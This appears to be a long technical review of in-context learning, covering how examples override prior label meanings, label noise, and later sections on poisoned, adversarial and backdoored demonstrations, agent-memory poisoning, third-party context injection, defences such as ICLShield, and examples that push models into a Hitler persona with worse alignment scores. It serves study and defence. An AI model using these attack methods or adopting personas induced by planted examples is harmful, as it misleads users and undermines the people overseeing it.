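and γ stands for A/(1 − α). In the worked case, the first example adds 1 unit of log-odds and the hundredth adds about 0.05.

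So the discount describes what models do, and the derivation gives no reason why later examples should count for less. Discounting can be reasonable, since examples from one spreadsheet may all share a mistake. But a possible shared mistake limits how high the probability can go, like the two-thirds limit when sabotage is possible, whereas this formula approaches 100% as examples are added.

How models divide their attention may partly explain the discount. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters label short sentences and found attention heads that attend from the new sentence to the labels of similar examples. One such head in Qwen3-4B gave those labels 18% of its attention in total when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so each label got a smaller share.

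### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested it mainly on personas. They gave the model up to 128 examples of an assistant answering as, for instance, a narcissist would, then asked it whether a statement was something it would say. For each number of examples, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 randomly drawn prompts, and they repeated this at different steering strengths. They then fitted the four constants separately for each model and dataset.

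With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 on held-out data, averaged over five personas, and 0.97 for the crossover points. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results, though the correlation for Qwen's crossover points was lower (0.91). The formula also fitted Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), which took on the personas after only a few examples. On a flipped-label task, in which each of the three sentiment labels for financial news was replaced with another, the correlation was 0.96.

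These fits are good, but they don't test whether the curve holds for longer prompts, because the held-out data came from new steering strengths at the same numbers of examples. A team that fits the curve to prompts with up to 30 examples therefore can't assume it will predict the effect of 300. A high correlation also doesn't rule out predictions that are consistently too high or too low.

Because the results are averaged, a smooth curve could come from prompts that each change gradually or from prompts that each flip abruptly at different points. The examples within each prompt also all agreed with each other, so the experiments didn't test what happens when some conflict.

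Very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance regardless of what the examples showed, and steering had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

### What happens near the crossover

With b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the reversed rule is 30% after ten examples and 62% after twenty. A program that always takes the most probable label would use the ordinary labels after ten examples and the reversed ones after twenty. If the number of examples it fetches varies between requests, two users with the same convention could get opposite answers.

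The discount makes this change more gradual. A 17th example raises the probability by about 3 points, whereas without the discount, a fifth would raise it by 23. The abrupt reversal comes from always choosing the most probable label. Sampling labels in proportion to their probabilities would avoid it, but would mix both conventions within a batch of reviews, which is probably worse.

The crossover also moves with anything that changes b, so it isn't a fixed property of a model. If a line in the prompt lowers b from −4 to −5, the crossover rises from 16 examples to 25. A test with one prompt template can't establish how many examples another template needs.

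Bayes' rule often calls for a much earlier crossover. In the earlier calculation for the film prompt, three flipped examples were enough to make relabelling the more likely explanation. Discounting the same evidence with α = 0.5 would raise that to six. A model with a late crossover will take longer than it should to follow a consistent convention, yet enough planted examples could still make it switch, since the formula doesn't limit their combined effect. Stating the convention, which changes b directly, is easier than supplying another forty examples.

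With very few examples, accuracy depends partly on whether any label appears twice. Gao and Gao found that Qwen3-4B gave the right made-up label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two and 96% with six. Attention heads in the early layers detect repeated labels, and in this model their signal helps activate later heads that look up matching examples. Without that signal, the later heads attend mostly to the first word of the prompt, which contains nothing useful to copy.

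They also trained tiny models from scratch to find out why such a switch would develop. When labels that occurred only once gave no guidance about the answer, the switch appeared in all four models that learned the task. It didn't appear when those labels were as reliable as repeated ones. The amount of evidence a model needs therefore depends partly on what was reliable in its training, and a developer might be able to change that amount. For someone writing a prompt, the practical point is to show each label at least twice.

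### Whether prior knowledge ever gives way completely

Kossen and colleagues thought that the gap in confidence between flipped and ordinary labels was "unlikely to disappear" with more examples. They were extrapolating from curves that had flattened, and couldn't test the prediction because their prompts had already reached the maximum length the models accept.

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) used far longer prompts, with hundreds of examples or more, and reported that these can override what a model learned in training. Liu cites the paper as showing that many examples can overcome biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that smaller models struggle to override the meanings of labels even with hundreds of examples. Both descriptions could be accurate if the outcome depends on the model.

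Bigelow and colleagues took their flipped financial labels from Agarwal and colleagues, so their experiment is the closest there is to a replication. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eventually gave the flipped labels, though it needed substantially more examples than it did for the personas. This is evidence that models of this size can make the switch, but it doesn't refute Kossen and colleagues, whose prediction was about confidence.

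In the formula, prior knowledge always affects the log-odds, but with enough examples it has almost no effect on the model's answer or confidence. With ordinary labels, training and the examples agree, so the log-odds start at +4 instead of the −4 for flipped labels. This difference of 8 stays the same however many examples follow. After 100 examples, the log-odds are 6 with flipped labels and 14 with ordinary ones, and both correspond to probabilities above 99.7%.

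Kossen and colleagues found instead that the gap in entropy levelled off while it was still large. The formula can produce a similar curve if the discount is steep. With b = −4, γ = 3 and α = 0.9, the probability of the flipped label is 61% after 50 examples, 68% after 100 and 88% after 1,000. A researcher using only 100 examples per prompt could easily mistake this slow rise for a plateau. Telling the two apart would require measuring entropy for both kinds of label in prompts with many hundreds of examples.

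Gao and Gao measured the two influences directly, though only with twelve examples. They wrote each prompt once with ordinary word labels and once with the labels swapped. For each version they recorded the margin, which is the log-odds of the label implied by the examples against the other label. Word meanings raise the margin in one version and lower it in the other, so half the sum of the two margins measures the pull of the examples, and half the difference measures the pull of the words:

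| Qwen3 base model | Margin, ordinary labels | Margin, flipped labels | Pull of the examples | Pull of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The examples' influence grew faster with model size than the words' influence, so larger models were better at following flipped labels. But the words' influence also grew, and the gap between the margins for flipped and ordinary labels widened from 2.2 to 5.7. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average margins correspond to odds of nearly 3 to 1 for a flipped label and about 850 to 1 for an ordinary one.

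Instruction tuning made both pulls about two and a half times stronger in the 4-billion-parameter model, to 7.30 for the examples and 6.75 for the words, so the flipped margin was still only about 0.55. A developer who looked only at the pull of the examples would overestimate how much tuning had increased the model's tendency to follow examples that contradict the words.

### Labels that change partway through

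If the order of the examples carries no information, Bayes' rule gives the same answer for every order. Kossen and colleagues tested whether language models also ignore order by changing the labels partway through a prompt. One version had N examples with ordinary labels followed by N with flipped labels, a second reversed this order, and a third alternated between the two. By the end, all three contained equal numbers of each.

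The models' predictions differed significantly between the versions for nearly every combination of model and task. The models leaned towards answers that matched the labels they had just seen, whether flipped or ordinary, and began to adjust as soon as the labels changed.

Kossen and colleagues count this as a departure from how an ideal learner would behave. That is right if the examples were shuffled. If they appear in the order they were written, the user may have changed the convention partway through, in which case the later examples should count for more. Suppose eight ordinary labels are followed by eight flipped ones, and the user mislabels 5% of examples by accident. This sequence is 19⁸, or about 17 billion, times more probable if the convention changed halfway than if the ordinary meaning applied throughout. Even if only one user in a million changes convention at that point,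 a change is by far the better explanation.

A model that simply favours recent text would often give the same answer, but it would do so even when the examples are shuffled and their order means nothing. The sequence could also come from merging two spreadsheets, one with its columns swapped. A break this clean is a good reason to ask the user before labelling anything.

### One wrong example among several

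Models' response to a single stray example is harder to defend. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* tested four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks where prior knowledge didn't help. One task was to work out which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stood for, and the other was to learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". Without examples, the models did no better than chance.

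The researchers then changed one example so that it followed a different rule, and repeated this for each position in the prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points, and by as much as 58 on the arithmetic task. It still fell when seven correct examples surrounded the wrong one.

Under Bayes' rule, one wrong example in eight would hardly change the conclusion. If the two candidate rules are equally likely at the start and 5% of examples are wrong, seven examples against one give odds of 19⁶, or about 47 million to 1, for the majority rule. Even if 20% are wrong, the odds are about 4,000 to 1. Bigelow and colleagues' formula is more cautious because of the discount. It subtracts the contrary examples from the supporting ones, so the stray example reduces the total evidence by a quarter, from 8 to 6. It would still favour the majority rule, by the same amount wherever the stray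 example appeared.

When the change turned a right answer on the arithmetic task into a wrong one, the new answer followed the stray example's rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B, so most of these errors weren't arbitrary. The damage also varied with the stray example's position, even though every example carried the same information.

A model may follow one example over seven that contradict it, even when it has no prior preference for what that example shows. A majority of correct examples therefore does not reliably protect against a typing mistake, at least in models of this size. The team can check for disagreement before using the prompt, for instance by removing each example in turn and seeing whether the answer changes.

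### One-sided and meaningless labels

In Liu's *In-Context Fixation*, the effect of giving every example the same label is easier to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Liu accepts that eight identical labels are strong evidence that the answer never varies. It also makes some sense that Qwen3-8B's accuracy collapsed when the last differing label was removed, because even one such label is strong evidence that the answer can vary.

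The effect of position makes much less sense. When Liu put one corrective example just before the test item, accuracy rose from zero to 100%, but the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect. Liu suggests ending every prompt with a correctly labelled example of a different class, but a model this sensitive to the last example will be just as sensitive if that example is mislabelled.

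Liu also replaced the labels with nonsense words, giving each animal description "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" or "orb" at random. Four models assigned these five words a combined 42% to 67% of the probability, and assigned less than 0.2% to "dog", the ordinary right answer. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should go back to ordinary answers because random nonsense contains no information, and concludes that the models are retrieving words from the label list instead of making inferences.

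That conclusion is too strong. Random labels don't help predict which of the five words comes next, but they are strong evidence of what kind of word it will be. After eight nonsense labels out of eight, a sensible reader would expect another. And the probability of "dog" was already tiny without any examples. In a related task with four animals, three models gave the correct animal's name a probability of 0.2% or less when the prompt contained no examples, because nothing indicated that the reply should be a single animal name. So it isn't clear that the nonsense labels suppressed "dog" at all.

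The four-animal task also suggests that some models don't treat the labels they have seen as a complete list. When the examples used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", Qwen3-8B still gave "dog" a probability of 41% for descriptions of dogs, half of what it gave when "dog" was among the labels. Llama-3.2-1B gave it 35%, but Pythia-1B, an older model, gave it only 4%.

Liu also argues from the models' internal processing. On the one-sided prompts, the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B represented the correct animal almost perfectly, and the upper layers then overrode it. Liu says no Bayesian calculation would work out the right answer and then discard it. But a model has to identify the animal before it can apply any rule about animals, including a reversed one, so the presence of the ordinary answer in the middle layers doesn't show that overriding it was a mistake.

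All six models in the main experiment were base models, without instruction tuning. Instruction-tuned models showed the same weakness when Liu gave them plain text, with gaps of 52 to 87 points between balanced and one-sided examples. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a gap of only 18 points in the chat format it was built for. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with one-sided examples than with balanced ones in its chat format, which Liu can't fully explain. The near-total failures may therefore be less common in chat products than in programs that send plain text to a base model.

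### Order when the examples agree

Order can matter even when no example is wrong. When Gao and Gao rearranged sets of twelve consistent examples, the average margin stayed the same, but the margin on half the prompts moved by more than 1 unit of log-odds. In the worked example with b = −4, where N examples provide √N of evidence, a change of 1 unit at the crossover has the same effect as adding about nine examples or removing about seven.

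The average held steady because two effects in Qwen3-4B roughly cancel over many prompts. The heads that look up labels give more weight to recent ones, while about two dozen other heads suppress whichever label came last. With those other heads disabled, the model was biased toward the most recent label. The two effects often don't cancel within a single prompt, so an average over random orders can hide a good deal of instability.

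Longer prompts help with some tasks. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that shuffling the examples made less difference in long prompts than in short ones. They also found that grouping examples with the same label lowered performance, so mixing favourable and unfavourable reviews is better than listing all of one kind first.

For tasks that need reasoning, adding examples can make accuracy depend more on their order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared accuracy across five random orders of the same set of examples, each with written-out reasoning and an answer. On reasoning tasks, the spread between orders grew as the number of examples increased. A team that gets stable results from a hundred labeled emails therefore can't count on the same stability from a hundred worked solutions.

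## Mistaken and poisoned examples

A longer prompt is also more likely to contain mistakes. If people mislabel 5% of examples, a set of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one wrong label, and a set of a hundred almost certainly contains several. The harm depends heavily on whether the mistakes have a common cause.

### Why random mistakes partly cancel

Suppose a model gives each new support ticket the most common label among similar examples. There are K possible labels, and a share ε of the examples have the wrong one. If the mistakes fall evenly on the other K − 1 labels, the right label has a share of 1 − ε and each wrong label has ε/(K − 1). The right label stays ahead as long as

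1 − ε > ε/(K − 1), or equivalently ε < 1 − 1/K

With four labels and mistakes spread evenly among the three wrong ones, the right label remains the most common until 75% of the examples are wrong. But if every mistake replaces the right label with the same wrong one, the wrong label becomes the most common once more than 50% of the examples are wrong. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) proves the same two limits for classifiers trained with suitable methods. Researchers call evenly spread mistakes symmetric noise and the other kind asymmetric noise, which *NLPrompt* (2024) describes as more damaging.

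In classification, language models tolerate a fair amount of random error in the example labels. Kossen and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy on film reviews stayed roughly constant until 60% of the labels were random. Only about 30% were wrong at that point, because a random choice between two labels is right half the time. The model's confidence in the right answers fell much earlier, when 20% of the labels were random. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), small models trained on artificial two-label tasks still classified new items well with 40% of the example labels flipped, close to the theoretical limit of 50%.

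*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 on much longer prompts, in which some examples had answers taken from other examples. Performance held up well while fewer than 25% of the examples were wrong, then fell notably. The fall was steepest on tasks the models know little about, such as translation into Bemba or Ewe, where they depend more on the examples.

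Random mistakes do more damage when the answers are free text. In *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024), the score on a set of factual questions fell from 14.5 with correct examples to 11.0 when 20% of the example answers were irrelevant, and to 4.2 when 60% were. A likely reason is that each question has its own answer, so the correct examples can't offset a wrong one, and the model can infer from the wrong examples that an answer needn't match its question. When 60% of the answers were wrong but relevant, the score fell less, to 6.4.

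Correct examples don't always cancel out wrong ones, even when they are a clear majority. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, a single wrong example often misled the small models.

### Mistakes with a common cause

If people mislabel 5% of reviews independently, the chance that all eight labels are wrong is about 4 in 100 billion, so a swapped column is a much more likely explanation than eight separate mistakes.

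Other accidents with a single cause leave no pattern. If someone sorts the label column of a spreadsheet without sorting the reviews, each review ends up beside an unrelated label, and about half the labels in a balanced set are wrong. The labeler seems to have been extremely careless, but undoing the sort would correct every label.

A biased annotator's errors are more regular than random mistakes but less regular than a rule. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (2024) describes an annotator who chose the label "Authority" more often than colleagues did, even when a text mentioned just one authority figure. Given examples from this annotator, Llama-2-7B got better at predicting the annotator's "Authority" labels. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels, rose from 0.135 to 0.217. For "Equality", where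 the annotator had no obvious habit, the score fell from 0.204 to 0.133. The margins of error are larger than these changes, so this is only weak evidence that models pick up an annotator's habits. Whether such a habit is a mistake depends on whose judgement the organisation wants the model to reproduce.

Adding examples protects against independent mistakes but not against shared ones. If each example independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is 20% with one example, 6% with five and 0.4% with fifteen. If a single cause makes all of them wrong 20% of the time, the chance stays at 20% however many examples there are.

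A team can check the examples for mistakes before using them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tests a method that ranks stored labels by how suspicious they look to a trained classifier. On news articles with real human errors, it ranked a wrong label above a right one 76.5% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The researchers also tested it on two sets of images after changing 40% of the labels in the affected classes to a similar class, such as from truck to car. On those sets, the figures were 99.2% and 93.5%. Most of the labels in each class were still right, so the classifier could compare the wrong ones with them. A complete column swap would not leave a majority of correct labels.

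Language models can also check the labels. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) uses them to find and correct errors in subjective annotations. But if a team has deliberately reversed the meaning of "negative", a check against the model's own answers will flag every label. Someone who knows the convention should therefore review the flagged labels before any are changed.

### Attacks that leave the labels correct

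If an attacker reverses labels, anyone who reads the examples may notice. Several experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested subtler attacks that changed the text of the examples but left each label suited to its text. Their success rates come from models now several generations old, so the results mainly show which kinds of attack are possible.

In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) let an attacker make small changes to the words and spelling of every example, but not to the labels or the new item. The attacker knew the new item and could repeatedly check how each change affected the model's probabilities. The researchers tested GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B on four classification tasks, and counted an attack as successful when the model mislabelled an item it had previously labelled correctly. In one case, a few misspellings in the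 examples led LLaMA-7B to classify an article about a retired footballer as one about an artist.

Against LLaMA-7B, the attack succeeded on 59.4% of encyclopedia articles with one example, 91.3% with four and 97.7% with eight. On film reviews, the rate rose more slowly, from 41.9% to 56.4%. The attack succeeded more often with eight examples than with one for all three models on all four tasks.

The attacker could edit every example in the experiment, so each additional one provided more text to alter. The result therefore doesn't show that adding honest examples makes a prompt less safe. Testing whether honest examples help would require adding more of them while keeping the number of altered examples fixed.

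The changes worked less well on items they weren't designed for. With eight examples altered to mislead the model about one article, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on other articles fell from 78.6% to 52.7%. When the attacker used fifteen articles to design the changes, accuracy on unseen ones fell to 21.7%. On a task that required judging whether one sentence follows from another, this stronger version lowered accuracy only from 63.9% to 57.7%.

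He and colleagues studied a more realistic attacker, who can alter a stored collection of examples but doesn't know the new items, the prompt template or necessarily even the model. The attacker could change up to five words or characters in each example, or add up to five tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end, and again left the labels alone. The application then drew five examples at random for each prompt. The researchers measured accuracy on five classification tasks and compared the attack with replacing every label at random. These are the results on film reviews when the attacker replaced words with synonyms throughout the collection:

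| Model | Unaltered examples | Random labels | Synonyms, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93.8% | 89.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% |

Changing a few words reduced accuracy far more than randomising all the labels. The attacker had designed the changes using Llama2-7B, which partly explains why the two OpenAI models were less affected. Llama2-7B's 18.5% accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The model must either have chosen the wrong label systematically or often have answered with neither label, but the accuracy figure doesn't show which.

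Altering only 10% of the collection lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy by more than 7 points, and altering 20% lowered it by 15. At 10%, about 41% of prompts would contain at least one altered example, so accuracy on those prompts must have fallen by about 17 points on average.

Both of these attacks lower accuracy, which a team might notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, put a trigger phrase into some examples that had the attacker's chosen label. Those labels were correct, but the model could learn to associate the phrase with the label. In a second version, the trigger was the wording of the template around the examples and the new item, so it didn't depend on what the user wrote.

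The researchers tested models of 1.3 to 180 billion parameters, including the OPT and Falcon families, on film reviews, offensive posts and news topics. They measured how often the models gave the attacker's label to items that belonged under another label when the trigger was present. The OPT models did so 95.0% of the time on average. Falcon-180B, the largest model tested, did so 86.6% of the time on film reviews with the trigger in the examples. Accuracy on ordinary items hardly changed, so a normal accuracy test would have missed the attack.

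Zhao and colleagues give no baseline rate for the same items with unaltered examples, so the 95.0% includes any items the models would have given that label anyway. This is a particular concern for the offensive posts, where the attack often reached 100% but ordinary accuracy was only about 73%. For one OPT model, the attack also depended on the trigger's position. Moving the trigger elsewhere in the text cut the success rate from 99.8% to 36.2%, and putting it at random places cut it to 19.8%.

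Checking labels can't detect any of these attacks, because none of the labels are wrong. Consistency isn't evidence of honesty either, since an attacker can make every example agree with the others. In fact, if people normally mislabel 5% of examples, a set of a hundred without an error would be unusual. As in the earlier calculation with a saboteur, more examples of the same kind don't help to identify who wrote them.

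### Newer models

In *ICLShield*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) repeated the backdoor attack on a wider range of models. On film reviews, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time with LLaMA-2-7B, 47.6% with LLaMA-3-8B and about 7% with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The highest rate for either GPT model was 11.8%, for GPT-4o on news topics. GPT-4o also mislabelled about 10% of ordinary news items, so some of the apparent successes may be simple mistakes.

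Size doesn't explain this resistance, since the attack succeeded every time against OPT-66B. Better training is a more likely explanation, but OpenAI's models differ from the others in too many ways to identify the cause.

A backdoor can also target the reasoning in worked solutions. On arithmetic problems, LLaMA-3-8B included the attacker's extra step in 98.3% of its responses and gave the attacker's intended answer in 69.1%. Ren and colleagues didn't report this test for GPT-4o, so its resistance on short classification tasks may not extend to worked solutions.

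Evidence from 2026 concerns unhelpful examples more than deliberate attacks. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* replaced film-review examples with negated versions, such as "I can't say that this film is wonderful", and changed the labels so they stayed correct. When all 32 examples were negated, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%, while the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models were almost unaffected. Replacing the examples with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, had only a mild effect. So the harm came from what the negated reviews suggested about the task, not just from losing useful examples.

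The same experiment shows how much ordinary examples can help. Llama-3.1-8B still scored 96.9% with 16 of the 32 examples negated at random, and 88.6% with 28 negated. Most of the drop in score came when almost no ordinary examples were left.

However, Rostami (2026) found in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* that correctly labelled example pictures could make newer models much worse at classifying images. The small model Qwen2-VL-2B classified 94% of images correctly with no examples, but only 38% with 64 examples. The size of the effect varied between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also affected. Nobody had tampered with the pictures, so a sudden fall in accuracy isn't proof of an attack.

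Reasoning may also help a model catch errors. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) found that models sometimes corrected themselves while reasoning, which weakened attacks on their training data. It is an open question whether the same happens with poisoned examples in a prompt, and published tests of attacks on examples don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

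### Defences that inspect or add examples

Some defences look for unusual text. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and awkward edits tend to raise it. In the film reviews He and colleagues tested, average perplexity was 5.5 for the original text, 6.7 after synonym changes and 7.8 after the attacker added extra tokens. The ranges overlap, so a filter strict enough to catch most synonym changes would also reject many unaltered reviews.

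Rewriting the examples worked better. When GPT-4 paraphrased them, Llama2-7B's accuracy rose from 20.4% to 80.2% where the attacker had added tokens, but only from 18.5% to 52.1% where the attacker had used synonyms. Where the attacker had not altered the examples, paraphrasing lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.1%. Paraphrasing could also remove the details of wording that a user's examples are meant to demonstrate.

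*Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoor attacks, describes a method called UniGuardian that hides random words in a prompt and flags the prompt if the output changes a lot. The method assumes that the output for an unpoisoned prompt will stay stable. But small models can change their answers because of one wrong example or a change in the order of examples, so a team would first need to measure how often the method flags the team's own unpoisoned prompts.

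A second model can screen the stored items. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), a screen using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 10.3% of poisoned items and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. Those rates may be acceptable when poisoning is common, but if one item in a thousand is poisoned, about 98% of the flagged items will be clean. The screen can still reduce the number of items people have to review.

Ren and colleagues' defence, ICLShield, doesn't try to find the poisoned examples. It adds clean ones from a trusted collection. Half are examples that resemble the existing prompt, and the other half are ones that the model labels correctly with high confidence. The theory behind it gives an upper limit on the attack's success:

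attack success ≤ 1/(R + 1)

R is the odds that the model has learned the ordinary task rather than the backdoor. If R is 1, the attack can succeed at most half the time, and if R is 9, at most 10% of the time. Each clean example multiplies R by the probability of its label under the ordinary task divided by the probability of that label under the backdoor.

For a well-hidden backdoor, that ratio should be close to 1 for most clean examples, because the backdoor doesn't affect ordinary items. An example provides strong evidence against the backdoor only if it contains something like the trigger and has a different label. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so ICLShield selects trusted examples that resemble the prompt. But in a test on a small model, choosing examples by confidence alone worked slightly better than choosing them by similarity alone, and the theory doesn't fully explain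 this result.

The defence greatly reduced the attack's success on film reviews for some models:

| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Ordinary accuracy, before | Ordinary accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 93.3% | 33.1% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 47.6% | 17.2% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| OPT-66B | 100% | 76.4% | 87.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.9% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

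ICLShield would give a team using LLaMA-3-8B a lot of protection with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. With OPT-66B, ordinary accuracy fell by 19 points and the attack still succeeded three quarters of the time. How the clean examples are chosen also matters. In Zhao and colleagues' own test on OPT-6.7B, an earlier defence that added clean examples only reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 99.2%, whereas ICLShield reduced it to 30.4%.

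Trusted examples can protect a task only if the defender already knows the correct labels. If a user has redefined "negative", ordinary examples from a trusted collection will contradict that definition. Returning to the zero-shot answer whenever the examples look suspicious has the same drawback.

### Who can write the examples

These attacks may seem to assume access that an attacker rarely has. Zhao and colleagues' attacker controls the whole deployment, including the examples, while users only submit queries. Someone with that much control could instead change the instructions or replace the model's answers. Wang and colleagues' attacker needs to see the model's probabilities and, in the basic version, the exact item to be classified. An outsider normally can't alter examples that a user types into a private chat, where honest mistakes are a much bigger concern.

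The objection is weaker when an application retrieves examples automatically from a store. The attacker that He and colleagues describe needs to change only part of the collection. Support systems store customers' messages, and shopping sites store sellers' descriptions, so outsiders often supply the text even if employees add the labels. An attack that leaves the labels correct suits this situation. The attacker may also write some of the later items and could then include a trigger in them.

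Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often save records of earlier work and retrieve them as examples. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on such memories, distinguishes between writing false content directly into the store and giving the agent misleading experiences from which it forms its own false memory. Restricting write access blocks only the direct attack, because in the indirect one the agent writes the false memory itself, which it has permission to do.

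Retrieval can also make a few poisoned records much more influential. Suppose eight records in a store of 10,000 are poisoned. If an application picks eight records at random, the prompt has less than a 1% chance of containing any of them. If it picks the eight most similar to the new item, an attacker who can predict the item might supply all eight. *MemVenom* (2026) demonstrated this kind of targeting against web agents. A few poisoned records ranked near the top when a trigger was present, and the agent rarely retrieved them otherwise.

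Picking examples at random would make such targeting harder, and it may reduce accuracy only slightly when the prompt has room for many examples. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, more elaborate selection methods significantly beat random choice in fewer than 15% of comparisons. Choosing similar examples did help when there were only a few, so teams with short prompts face a trade-off between accuracy and protection. They could instead limit how many examples in a prompt come from the same contributor, though an attacker with several accounts could get around the limit.

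Even a private conversation may contain text from outsiders if the user has connected other services to it. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) describes how one third-party app can insert text into the context that ChatGPT shares with other apps. The model may then pass wrong information, such as a different search location, to a second app after the first has behaved normally. Users can't see the raw context, so they have almost no way to tell which app was responsible. An application therefore can't assume the user wrote everything in a conversation, and has to record where each piece of text came from before the model combines it with the rest.

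## What examples should not be able to change

Even accurate examples that the user wrote can lead a model into conduct the user has no authority to request. A user can decide that "positive" means an unhappy customer, because the labels belong to the user, who also has to live with the results. But no number of examples of an assistant helping with a poisoning gives the user the authority to decide that a model should do so.

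### Authority and evidence

The calculation for the film prompt was about what the user wanted, which determines what a label means but not what is safe. Even when examples clearly show what the user wants, they aren't evidence that the user is entitled to it.

One way to apply this is to replace the examples with a direct request for what they imply. The model should grant the request "Label favourable reviews 'negative'", so examples can reasonably have the same effect. Examples that amount to "Tell me how to poison someone without getting caught" should fail, because the model should refuse that request. Examples can at best show what the user wants as clearly as a plain request does, so they should never get the user more than asking would.

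Examples should be compared with a request that states its purpose, because examples can reveal a purpose too. Five hundred emails sorted into "phishing" and "genuine" suggest that someone is building a filter, which matters, but the user could also say so. The emails don't prove that purpose, since a scammer can paste in the same five hundred. As with relabelling and sabotage, evidence that honest and malicious users would supply equally doesn't change the odds of which one is asking.

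A model should sometimes do less in response to examples than it would in response to an explicit request. A teacher who writes "Answer as Hitler would have, for a history lesson" has asked for the persona and explained what the answers are for. Someone who pastes in facts about Hitler's life may only want help with a quiz.

### Harmless facts about a notorious person

In a February 2026 blog post, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalization*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested how such facts affect a model. They filled the prompt with questions and first-person answers about Hitler's life, none of which identified him on its own. One answer gave the speaker's birthplace as Austria, near the German border, and others were about his favourite music and daily habits. All the answers were true, and none described bad conduct or expressed a political opinion.

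The researchers then asked ten further questions, each in a separate conversation that began with the same facts. Five tested the model's stated identity by asking for its name, birthplace, parents' names and year of birth. The other five came from an existing test for misaligned behaviour, and included questions about what the model would do as ruler of the world and what it really thought about women and men. For each number of facts, they asked every question 20 times, which gave 100 answers on identity and 100 on alignment. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the alignment answers from 0 to 100.

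Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler in half of its answers after about 6 facts, and in nearly all of them after 15. Its alignment score fell from about 92 with no facts to about 53 after around 10, and to 20–30 after 32. The belief-dynamics formula of Bigelow and colleagues fit the identity results well.

Bayes' rule would predict a sharp change. If each fact is true of Hitler and of one in ten other people, six independent facts multiply the odds that they describe Hitler by a million. The facts were therefore good evidence of whose life they described. They were much less reason for Llama to adopt his opinions, because nobody had asked it to.

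The identity score is therefore less worrying than it sounds, since a model that gives Hitler's year of birth after a string of answers in his voice has continued an obvious pattern. Even the alignment score may include some answers that a user would have wanted. In early follow-up work, Berczi and colleagues found that models sometimes show awareness that they are imitating someone, in either first-person or third-person answers, and sometimes show none. A reply that reports what Hitler would have done is far less harmful than one that offers his views as advice, but an average score doesn't distinguish between them.

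The effect was weaker in other models. Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the three. GPT-4.1 came to identify as Hitler about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. However, a model that resists one character won't necessarily resist another. GPT-4.1 was much more susceptible to the Terminator, the film robot that is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. With prompts set in 1984, a single fact made about 44% of its answers evil, whereas Llama reached only about 30% after 32 facts.

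Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names had essentially no effect on the model's persona, even when the prompt contained 90 of them. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the facts have to point to a coherent character whom the model knows well from training. These results also make it unlikely that a long list of questions and answers would have lowered Llama's alignment score regardless of its content.

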